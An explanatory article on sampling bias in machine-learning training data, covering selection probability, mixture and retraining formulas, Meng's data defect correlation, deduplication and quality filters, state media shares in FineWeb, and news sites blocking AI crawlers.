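# Sampling bias in training-data collection and how to simulate its effect on models over time

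## Samples, sources and what it means for data to be biased

Sampling bias is a mismatch between a data set and the population it is meant to represent, caused by how the examples were selected. A data set can be biased in this way even if every example in it is accurate. Statisticians knew about the problem long before machine learning. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest collected more than two million postal survey replies and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election. Roosevelt won by a large margin. The replies had come from the magazine's readers, car owners and telephone users, who were richer than the electorate. George Gallup's organisation predicted the winner correctly from a sample of 50,000 people.

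Machine learning has the same weakness because a model learns its behaviour from a collection of examples called a training set. The *target distribution* is the stated population that those examples should represent, with each kind of example at its proper frequency. Bias here always means a departure from that distribution. A *source* is any party or channel that supplies samples, such as a website, publisher, hospital or group of users.

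### Where training data comes from

The training data for a large language model comes from many sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl (a nonprofit's public archive of web pages), pages that the company's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, material from partners, user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, text generated by other models, and examples that experienced professionals helped to write. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus commercially licensed data and physical texts that the company acquired. For scale, Common Crawl's August 2026 archive holds 2.14 billion pages.

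Each of these channels excludes some material. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away with a file called robots.txt, and both companies say their crawlers respect it (Anthropic adds "where appropriate") and do not bypass paywalls. The conversation data leaves out users who opt out. Developers then delete duplicates and pages that a filter scores as poor. Any of these steps can skew the data without anyone intending it.

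Outsiders can hardly measure the result for commercial models. European Union law requires public summaries of training data, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require the exact mix of sources. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded Anthropic's summary, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset the summary describes. Most of the reliable figures therefore come from open collections such as C4 and FineWeb, which researchers made by filtering Common Crawl.

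### Why training assumes a representative sample

Training adjusts a model until its average error on the training set, called the empirical risk, is low. Developers want a low average error over the whole population, called the risk, but they cannot compute it because they never have data for the whole population. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the empirical risk is used as a substitute for the risk.

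The substitution works if the training samples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later be used on. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, call this the standard formulation of machine learning and add that it often fails in practice. This matters because an average over the training set counts each kind of example as often as it occurs there, so a kind that occurs twice as often has twice the weight in training. A language model also learns these frequencies, since its task is to assign probabilities to text.

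### Selection probability

Let z be a possible example, say a patient's record, and let p(z) be its frequency in the target distribution. The *selection probability* s(z) is the chance that such an example ends up in the training set. The collected data then follow the distribution

q(z) = s(z) p(z) / S, where S = Σ s(z) p(z).

The collected distribution q(z) is proportional to s(z) times p(z). Dividing by S, the average selection probability over the population, only makes the frequencies add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a selected record is of kind z equals the chance of selecting that kind, times how common the kind is, divided by the chance of selecting anything. Cortes and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to recover p from q, which is the basis of correction by reweighting.

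Suppose a district has 10,000 patients, 3,000 of them aged 65 or over. The local clinic enters 20% of the older patients in its research database but only 10% of the younger ones. That gives 600 older and 700 younger records, so older patients make up 46% of the database but only 30% of the district. If an illness affects 20% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones, 950 people in the district have it, or 9.5%. In the database, 155 out of 1,300 have it, or 11.9%.

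All 1,300 records are accurate, and so is the illness rate within each age group, but the pooled rate is wrong. If the clinic doubled both recording rates, the database would double in size but the bias would stay the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the rates.

Comparing s(z) with the average S, which is 13% here, shows who is over- or under-represented. Older patients, at 20%, are over-represented by a factor of about 1.5. Younger patients, at 10%, are under-represented, with about three quarters of their proper share. Complete exclusion, s(z) = 0, cannot be corrected from the data. If the clinic recorded no younger patients at all, the database would hold no information about their illness rate, and no arithmetic on the remaining records could supply it. Dive into Deep Learning shows this with the correction formula, which would have to give a missing kind of example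 infinite weight.

Theoretical work tends to assume that every example in the population has a non-zero probability of being selected. Cortes and colleagues make this assumption when they derive their correction, and so does *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022). Real collections often violate it. For example, a page behind a paywall has no chance of entering a crawl that stops at paywalls, unless a copy exists outside the paywall.

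### What the selection depends on

Many examples have two parts: features x, such as age and symptoms, and a label y, such as whether the patient is ill. The damage from biased selection depends largely on whether the features or the label influence which examples are selected.

**Covariate shift:** s(x, y) = s(x), so q(y | x) = p(y | x) while q(x) ≠ p(x).

In the clinic example, selection depends only on the features, as long as age is recorded as one of them. A model can still learn the right illness rate for each age group, though it has data on fewer young patients.

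**Label shift:** s(x, y) = s(y), so q(x | y) = p(x | y) while q(y) ≠ p(y).

Selection can depend on the label alone. If a clinic records every ill patient but only one in ten healthy patients, its records will accurately show what ill patients look like but greatly overstate their share of all patients.

**Outcome-dependent selection:** s(x, y) varies with y at the same x, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x).

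When sampling depends on the outcome, two people with identical features can have different chances of entering the data. Label shift is the simple case in which selection depends only on the outcome. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable detection of propagating sampling bias in prediction models*, study a version confined to one subgroup, which they call differential sampling bias. They redraw the subgroup's records with weight Δ for people who have the outcome and weight 1 for those who do not, which multiplies the odds of the outcome by Δ. If the subgroup's true rate is 20%, or odds of one to four, setting Δ = 2 changes the odds to one to two and the rate in the data to 33%. A model that learns this data perfectly will give the wrong risk for everyone in the subgroup, and more data collected the same way will not correct the error.

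Policing provides a real-world example of biased data. Heavy use of stop-and-search in mostly minority neighbourhoods, together with individual officers' biases, led to far more marijuana arrests of Black people, although rates of use were similar across the population. The arrest records therefore misrepresent who uses the drug, even if each one is accurate.

These categories depend on what the data set records. If the clinic deletes the age column, its selection by age becomes outcome-dependent selection, because age and illness are correlated and the model can no longer tell the age groups apart. The categories also get confused in practice. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate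 the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The textbook classifies this as extreme covariate shift, but by the notation above it looks worse, because healthy older men had a selection probability close to zero and nearly every older man in the data was therefore ill. The textbook considers the problem unlikely to be correctable by conventional methods.

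### What "in-distribution" means

An *in-distribution* sample is one that could have come from the target distribution, with its correct label. A source contains only such samples if p(z) > 0 wherever q(z) > 0. Cortes and colleagues include this condition in their definition of the problem, requiring that every example that can occur in the biased data can also occur in the true distribution. A source that is biased in this sense contains genuine samples in the wrong proportions.

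People often use the phrase more loosely, to describe a whole batch of data that matches the target, but here it describes single samples. The difference matters in practice because an auditor could check all 1,300 clinic records against the patients' files, find no mistake, and still miss the bias. It appears only when someone compares the age distribution of the records with that of the district.

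### Biased relative to what?

The clinic's auditor can look up the age structure of the district, but there is no such register for open text. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model's goal as approximating a "true" probability distribution over texts, but nobody can know that distribution. Developers instead use a very large sample and assume that it came from the right population. That population could be everything on the public web, everything people write, or the views of everyone who speaks a language, and these would call for quite different training sets.

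Even collections of web text made from the same source can have different distributions. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which were all made from Common Crawl with similar cleaning steps. They trained a small language model to guess which collection a passage came from, and it was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for chance. Formatting explains some of this accuracy. On C4 and FineWeb alone, removing it reduced accuracy from about 87% to 72%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. Models also predicted text from C4 or FineWeb better when they had been trained on that same collection. Three collections that differ this much cannot all match the same target distribution. Mansour and Heckel first called these differences "bias" but later switched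 to "fingerprints", because "bias" might make readers think of social stereotypes.

A claim of bias therefore needs a stated reference. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and judged it under-represented compared with US demographics. Their automatic classifier flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in each corpus, excluding one corpus restricted to educational text. These shares are probably too high, since human annotators found recognisable features of the variety in fewer than half of the flagged C4 texts. US demographics are still a debatable reference, because they measure shares of people rather than documents. Groups publish different amounts online, and people who speak the variety do not write everything in it.

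The same study allows a comparison that avoids this dispute. C4 exists in two versions, before and after a filter that removes pages containing words on a block list, so the unfiltered version can serve as the reference. By the researchers' counts, the filter kept about 92% of all documents but only about 63% of those classified as African American Language. These percentages estimate s(z) for that step alone and don't measure how well the unfiltered corpus represented any group.

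The size of a share depends on its denominator. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) searched FineWeb for pages from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In the English crawls of 2025, 93% of state media pages came from outlets under state editorial control, but state media as a whole made up only 0.19% of all English pages. It made up 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Totals also depend on whether repeated copies count. The paper found 118 million articles, but only 58 million after removing copies that recurred across crawls.

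Government-scripted news is the hardest case for any definition of biased data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread elsewhere.

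All of this is real web text. If the target is the Chinese web as a crawler finds it, the scripted articles may well appear at their correct frequency, in which case there is no sampling bias. If the target is what Chinese speakers would write without directives and censors, the skew is large, because the state floods the web with some texts and removes others. Nobody can observe that second population, so nobody can measure the bias exactly. Waight and colleagues use topics such as football and the weather as a more modest reference, since the state has little reason to script them.

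They also compare the mechanism to data poisoning, but note that the mechanism does not require intent. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change a model's behaviour, usually with altered, mislabelled or fabricated samples. For example, an attacker might label malicious files as harmless so that a virus scanner trained on them lets similar files through.

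## How one biased source changes the whole training set

A training set that draws on several sources follows a weighted average of their distributions. If source i supplies n_i of the n documents, its *source share* is w_i = n_i / n, and the collected distribution is

q(z) = w₁ q₁(z) + w₂ q₂(z) + … + w_k q_k(z),

where q_i(z) is the frequency of documents of kind z within source i. To isolate one source S with share w, pool all the others and write r(z) for their combined distribution:

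q(z) = (1 − w) r(z) + w q_S(z).

Averages obey the same rule. Let g be any number that one can compute from a document, such as its length, or a 1 if it favours some view and a 0 if it doesn't. Then

average with S − average without S = w × (average in S − average in the other sources).

If a source supplies 2% of the documents in a training set, and 95% of its documents favour a view that half of the other documents favour, it raises the overall share favouring that view by 0.02 × 45, or 0.9 percentage points. The effect can be much larger for a quantity with no upper limit, such as document length. If the source's documents are 50 times as long as the others, the average length nearly doubles and the source supplies half of all the text. Language models train on tokens, so a source's share of documents can badly understate its share of the training data when its documents are long.

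The *total variation distance* measures how far apart two whole distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes, which equals half the sum of all the differences:

TV(q, r) = ½ Σ |q(z) − r(z)|.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The mixture formula gives q(z) − r(z) = w (q_S(z) − r(z)), and therefore

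TV(q, r) = w × TV(q_S, r) ≤ w.

A source that makes up 2% of the data can change the frequency of any kind of document by at most two percentage points, no matter how biased it is.

This shift is measured relative to the other sources, so it equals the bias relative to the target distribution p only if those sources match p. Otherwise, S may add to the existing bias or offset some of it. For example, a source containing only African American Language would be extremely lopsided, but adding a modest amount of it to C4 would bring that corpus closer to US demographics.

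### A small share of the data, a large share of a topic

The two-point limit applies to frequencies across the whole training set. But a question to a model usually concerns one subject, so the split of views among the documents on that subject matters. Suppose a million documents include some on topic T, and some of those take view A.

| | Documents | On topic T | Taking view A | View A as share of topic |
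|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources | 980,000 | 4,900 | 2,450 | 50% |
| Source S | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Together | 1,000,000 | 6,900 | 4,350 | 63% |

Source S supplies 2% of the training data but 29% of the documents on topic T, and it raises the share of those documents that express view A from 50% to 63%. The rule for averages gives the same increase within the topic: 0.29 × (95 − 50) ≈ 13 points, where 95 and 50 are the percentages of documents on T that express view A in S and in the other sources.

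Adding S hardly changes the training set as a whole. Documents taking view A on T rise from 0.25% to 0.435% of the total. With documents sorted into three kinds (view A on T, other views on T, and everything else), the total variation distance between the data with and without S is 0.0019. An auditor who compared only these overall frequencies could easily miss a 13-point shift on T.

S gains its large share of the topic by specialising. Let τ_S be the fraction of S's documents that are on T, and τ_r the same fraction for the other sources. S's share of the topic, w_T, then satisfies

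w_T / (1 − w_T) = [w / (1 − w)] × [τ_S / τ_r].

In this example, 10% of S's documents are about T, compared with 0.5% of documents from other sources. That rate is 20 times as high, so the odds that a document comes from S rise from 2 to 98 in the whole training set to 40 to 98 among documents about T. Similarly, the Chinese state-scripted articles that Waight and colleagues traced make up a larger share of the Chinese-language documents naming political leaders or institutions than of Chinese-language documents in general.

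S can also increase its influence without growing. To raise view A's share to 75%, S would need about 6,100 documents on T, which it could supply within its existing 20,000 by covering T in 31% of them instead of 10%. View A's share can't exceed 95%, its share within S, and would approach that limit only if nearly all the documents on T came from S.

Other sources can shift the balance by leaving. Suppose some publishers block the crawler, and half of the other documents on T disappear, evenly across views. That leaves 2,450, of which 1,225 take view A. S now supplies 45% of the topic, and view A reaches 3,125 out of 4,450, or 70%. The documents from S haven't changed, and they still make up 2% of the whole training set. Something similar happened in English web crawls in 2024. Li and colleagues found that the number of pages from independent state-funded outlets fell several-fold because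 publishers opted out.

### How the share changes over time

Developers collect new data, retrain the model and deploy it again, and each such cycle is a *retraining round*. How S's share changes depends on whether they keep the old data.

Suppose they keep everything. The first training set has n₀ documents, a fraction w₀ of them from S. Each later round adds m documents, a fraction s of them from S. After t rounds the share is

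w_t = (n₀ w₀ + t m s) / (n₀ + t m).

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) likewise represents each round's training distribution as a mixture of old and new data. Some of the new data in that paper comes from the previous model's outputs, while the new data here comes from an outside source.

If each round replaces the last, the old data drops out and the share is simply w_t = s.

In this example, n₀ = 1,000,000, w₀ = 2%, m = 200,000 and s = 10%. S stops supplying documents after round 10, and the other sources supply the missing documents. The replacement case depends only on the fractions.

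| Round | Share of S, old data kept | Share of S, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 10% |
| 11 | 6.9% | 0% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 0% |
| 25 | 3.7% | 0% |

Keeping old data slows the rise in S's share, but it slows the recovery even more. The gap between the current share and s halves once there are as many new documents as old ones. That takes five rounds at the start, when the archive holds a million documents. By round 10 the archive holds three million, so if S stops then, its share takes another 15 rounds to halve. Replacing the old data each round exposes the model to the full effect immediately and removes it just as fast. If a developer keeps only the last few rounds, the share is the average over those rounds, so it changes more slowly than with replacement but faster than when all the data is kept.

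The formula also works when applied only to the documents on a single topic. Even an archive that goes back to 2013 has no old documents about an event from last month, so n₀ is zero and S's share of that topic equals s from the first round.

### Why more data does not help

The shift does not depend on the size of the training set. If every source supplied a hundred times as many documents, the sources' shares would stay the same, and so would the shift. In the example, a random sample of 6,900 documents on T would typically misestimate view A's share by about 0.6 points. With 690,000 documents, that random error would fall to 0.06 points, but the shift would still be 13 points.

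The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for this kind of error. Take a population of N members, each with a value G, and let R be 1 for members whose value enters the data and 0 for the rest. If n members enter, the sampled fraction is f = n/N, and

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of G in the population, and ρ is the correlation between R and G, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*. ρ is positive if members with high values of G are more likely to enter the data.

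Because R is 1 with frequency f and 0 otherwise, its mean is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The sample average is the mean of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), so the difference between the two averages is ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f). This holds however the selection works, as long as the recorded values are correct.

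The clinic example from the previous section shows that even a small correlation can be harmful. The illness rate in the clinic's database was 11.9%, while the true rate was 9.5%. With f = 0.13 and σ = 0.29, a correlation of only 0.03 is enough to produce that error. A random sample of about 145 patients would typically have given an estimate as accurate as the one from the clinic's 1,300 patients.

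The three factors depend on one another. Doubling both of the clinic's recording rates raises f to 0.26 and shrinks the square root, but it also raises the correlation to 0.05, so the error stays the same. Collecting more data in the same skewed way would remove the error only if the clinic came close to recording everyone.

Random sampling keeps the correlation ρ tiny, at around 1/√N. Nothing keeps it that small when people choose for themselves whether to respond. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data on half of a population is worth no more than a random sample of 400. From a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are also worth about 400 random ones.

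Such a correlation can be calculated only when someone knows the true average. Covid-19 vaccination in the United States offered a rare chance, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the count for May 2021:

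- Delphi–Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 points too high.
- The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high.
- Axios–Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was 4.2 points too high.

By the end of May, the Facebook survey estimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake at 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53% (Harvard, 2021). By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and responding to the survey would produce an error that large in a population of 255 million adults. A random sample of nine people would typically be about as far off. Bradley and colleagues put the survey's effective sample size in April below 10. The survey's large size also made its wrong estimate look precise, because the usual formulas gave a margin of error close to zero.

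The Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users and did not weight its answers by education or race. It under-represented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points. The missing weights cannot fully explain the error, because Household Pulse weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its waves using only age and gender, the error grew by one point, to 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than the weights. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the CDC's figure, so a small sample did not guarantee accuracy.

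The Facebook survey's operators accept that it overestimated vaccine uptake but dispute the conclusion. In *Big data, big problems*, a response to a preprint, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue that they built the survey to spot trends and local outbreaks, and that a steady bias cancels out in comparisons. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match even the survey's much poorer ranking in late March. They also object that the data defect correlation mixes selection with wrong answers, and Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation captures both.

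The argument about rankings is sound, and an effective sample size of 10 is a poor measure of how useful the survey was for ranking. The argument about trends is weaker because the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising.

Meng's formula applies directly to simple averages over the training data, such as the share of documents that take view A, but it does not predict how a model will answer a particular question. It also requires a population size, which nobody can state for open text, whereas the mixture formula requires only the shares and contents of the sources. Both formulas imply that extra data reduces the bias only if it changes the mix, for example by adding documents on T from other sources. Adding more from every source in the usual proportions would not help.

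### Duplicates, filters and weights

The mix of sources changes between collection and training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) notes that web corpora typically go through filtering and deduplication, and developers may then repeat some documents or give some sources extra weight. If a step keeps a fraction k_S of the documents from source S and a fraction k_r of the others, it multiplies the odds that a document comes from S by k_S / k_r. Repeating documents works the same way, with a k above 1. A step that affects all sources equally leaves the bias unchanged.

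**Deduplication** can lower or raise view A's share. Suppose S's 2,000 documents on T are really 200 articles, each posted on ten websites. Removing the copies leaves 200, and view A falls from 63% to 52%. If instead S rewords every article and each article from the other sources appears twice, deduplication removes half of the other sources' documents and none of S's. View A then rises to 70%, as it did when publishers withdrew.

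Reworded copies can escape deduplication because the usual method looks for shared strings of words. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used to build FineWeb. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and condenses them into 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group, and the method keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster of duplicates. Two pages that share 75% of their combined sequences have a 77% chance of matching, but the chance falls to 5% if they share 50%.

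How often a page is repeated in the training data also depends on whether developers remove duplicates within each crawl or across all crawls. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Common Crawl often revisits pages that have not changed. If developers deduplicate each crawl separately, such a page counts again in every crawl that includes it. FineWeb, which covers English, is deduplicated this way, whereas its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2, is deduplicated across all crawls within each language. The state media pages that Li and colleagues collected reflect this difference. Keeping one copy per web address cut the English pages from 79 million to 21 million, but the multilingual ones only from 39 million to 37 million.

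We can't tell from those figures whether deduplication would reduce state media's share of English text, because other pages recur too. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all 96 crawls, about 4 trillion tokens remained, against 20 trillion when they deduplicated each crawl separately. The stricter method barely improved the models, although they had expected it to. Using a crawl from 2013, they trained one model on the text that the stricter method had kept and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The model trained on the removed text was better. Deduplication had increased the share of junk in the kept text, including advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, which stayed in because nothing else resembled them.

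In a narrow field, copies can make up most of the data. *Primus* (2025) extracted 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text from FineWeb, and deduplication reduced them to 0.23 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated text did better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on an equally large sample with the copies left in.

**Quality filters** can change shares even more, because they discard so much data. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a classifier scores as educational. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion. If all of S's documents passed a filter that strict, S would grow from 2% of the data to more than 20%. A source of polished prose could gain share this way whatever its views, while informal writing would lose it. C4's block list, for example, removed a disproportionate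 share of documents in African American Language.

Developers can set the shares directly with weights. *FineWeb2* (2025) removes duplicates but records how many copies each document had, then repeats some up to ten times. The number of repeats depends on how often documents with that many copies pass the quality filters. In most languages, the filters remove a larger share of pages with no copies or very many, so pages with a moderate number are repeated most. If such a scheme repeated S's documents on T three times and the others once, S would supply 55% of the documents on T, and view A's share would reach 75%.

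Giving S's documents less weight reduces the shift but wastes some data. Bradley and colleagues give the standard formula for this loss: n documents with unequal weights are equivalent to n / (1 + CV²) equally weighted ones, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Counting each of S's documents on T as a tenth of a document reduces the shift from 13 points to 2. The 6,900 documents are then equivalent to about 5,300, which raises the typical random error only from 0.6 to 0.7 points. If S is the biased source, the smaller shift is well worth this increase in random error. Meng similarly concludes that when data sets are combined, small, high-quality sources should get far more weight than their size suggests.

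Developers usually choose these settings for other reasons. Penedo and colleagues compared their options by training small models and scoring them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as grade-school science questions. They would have accepted a filter that improved those scores even if it doubled one source's share of a political topic.

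## How the sources of web training data have changed since 2013

The example in the previous section used invented shares, but real ones are available for open corpora such as FineWeb, which record each page's web address and the crawl it came from. Recent audits show that the mix of news sources in these corpora has changed a lot since 2013, mainly because some publishers withdrew.

### State media in English crawls

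The longest record covers state media. Li and colleagues built it from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media companies by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for each company's newspapers, stations and news agencies, then checked the addresses by hand. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets in 173 countries. They then extracted every page on those sites from FineWeb, which covers English crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2025, and from FineWeb2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024. After excluding countries with fewer than 10,000 pages and languages with fewer than 100,000, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

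State Media Monitor has seven levels of control. Li and colleagues merged the three strictest into "controlled" and the other four into "independent". Russia's RT and Qatar's Al Jazeera count as controlled, while Britain's BBC counts as independent. The labels describe who has power over the newsroom, not whether the reporting is accurate.

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying these figures gives each group's share of the whole corpus:

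| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of English text grew by only about a quarter, while independent outlets' share fell to about a twentieth of what it was. The jump from 39% to 93% therefore comes mostly from the loss of independent pages.

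The change had two stages. In 2016 the controlled share rose from 36% to 60% between two consecutive crawls. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of controlled pages, which more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The crawls were only about a month apart, and outlets are unlikely to double their output that quickly, so the crawler probably began to fetch more of what they had already published.

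In the second stage, the independent publishers mentioned in the previous section withdrew, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues date this shift to late 2024, but their crawl-by-crawl figures show that it began earlier, with the controlled share rising from about 67% in early 2023 to 80% by mid-2024 and 93% by mid-2025. They base their explanation on page counts rather than the outlets' own crawler rules, but studies of those rules largely support it.

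The 93% also depends on ratings from 2025, which Li and colleagues applied to every year. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled, so even a Voice of America article from 2014 counts as controlled. The agency accounts for about 9 million of the 79 million English pages. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, but from 33% to 82%, and independent outlets' share of English text falls roughly sevenfold rather than twentyfold.

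Two other gaps affect comparisons over time and between countries. The address list is current, so outlets that have changed address may be missing from the early crawls. Countries whose state media is mostly radio and television, such as India, barely appear.

### Small languages and single topics

State media has never made up more than about 0.6% of an English crawl, because there is so much other English text. Its share is much larger in languages with little text online.

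| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 59% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 60% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 3% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 75% |

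The Uyghur figure amounts to only about 30,000 pages, equal to less than 0.01% of the Russian collection. None of those pages come from outlets with an independent rating. The 41% that are not from controlled outlets come from unrated ones.

Public broadcasters supply the state media pages in Māori and Nynorsk, so a high share of state media does not necessarily mean government control. These pages may be among the best text available in those languages, but they give one organisation's choice of subjects and style unusual weight. The figures pool all the crawls, so they do not show whether the shares have grown.

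Even in English, one side can supply most of the text on a topic. The collection holds 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media and 160,000 from Ukrainian state media. Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements from a set of articles by controlled outlets in the two countries, then grouped the statements by topic. In English, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most topics related to Crimea, including the 2014 referendum. In the two countries' own languages, where the sets of articles were closer in size, Russian outlets supplied 65% of the statements on the referendum, and Ukrainian outlets led on some other topics. Russian outlets also wrote in English that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

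This comparison leaves out private newspapers, encyclopaedias and all other English-language sources on Crimea. It shows how unequal two rival sources can be, but not what a model trained on the whole corpus would learn about Crimea.

### Which publishers shut out AI crawlers

OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, and many news sites soon used the file to block it. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. They compiled the two lists using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political leaning. They fetched each site's file from seven locations worldwide and searched it for the names of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation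 sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their files, while misinformation sites named an average of fewer than one.

For the history, they used six sets of snapshots from the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages. The share of reputable sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and almost 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. The figures for two individual crawlers, GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, show the same divide:

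| Snapshot | Reputable sites barring CCBot | Misinformation sites barring CCBot | Reputable sites barring GPTBot | Misinformation sites barring GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% | 16.3% | 2.2% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% | 45.1% | 2.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% | 52.8% | 1.9% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% | 52.4% | 2.8% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% | 52.0% | 3.4% |
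| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% | 52.5% | 4.8% |

The CCBot columns matter most for FineWeb, which consists of Common Crawl pages. Their steep rise in late 2023 and early 2024 fits the first part of the decline in independent state media. There was no equally steep rise during the later part, when the controlled share went from 80% to 93%. Decisions by a few large organisations could explain the difference, since outlets in Australia, Britain and Canada supplied more than half of the independent English pages that Li and colleagues found, and a handful of decisions could remove most of those pages.

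The filter formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect. If Common Crawl obeys these rules, it keeps about 52% of the reputable sites and 97% of the misinformation sites. The odds that a page comes from a misinformation site rather than a reputable one then rise by a factor of 1.9. If misinformation sites had supplied 10% of the pages from the two groups before, they would supply 17% afterwards. This assumes the sites that left were as large as the ones that stayed.

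A robots.txt file is only a request, and some sites also refuse requests from crawlers that identify themselves. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting each homepage under a neutral name and then under two names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. Among reputable sites, 24.8% refused ClaudeBot and 18.0% refused Anthropic-AI. Among misinformation sites, the figures were 25.6% and 10.2%.

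In robots.txt, 42% of reputable sites barred ClaudeBot, compared with 3% of misinformation sites. If refused requests are also counted, the crawler loses at least 42% of reputable sites and roughly a quarter of misinformation sites, a much narrower gap. The reputable sites' refusals also matched their robots.txt rules more often. Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both crawler names, 230 barred both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both. The researchers did not test CCBot or GPTBot this way, so their data don't show whether the gap for Common Crawl narrows as much.

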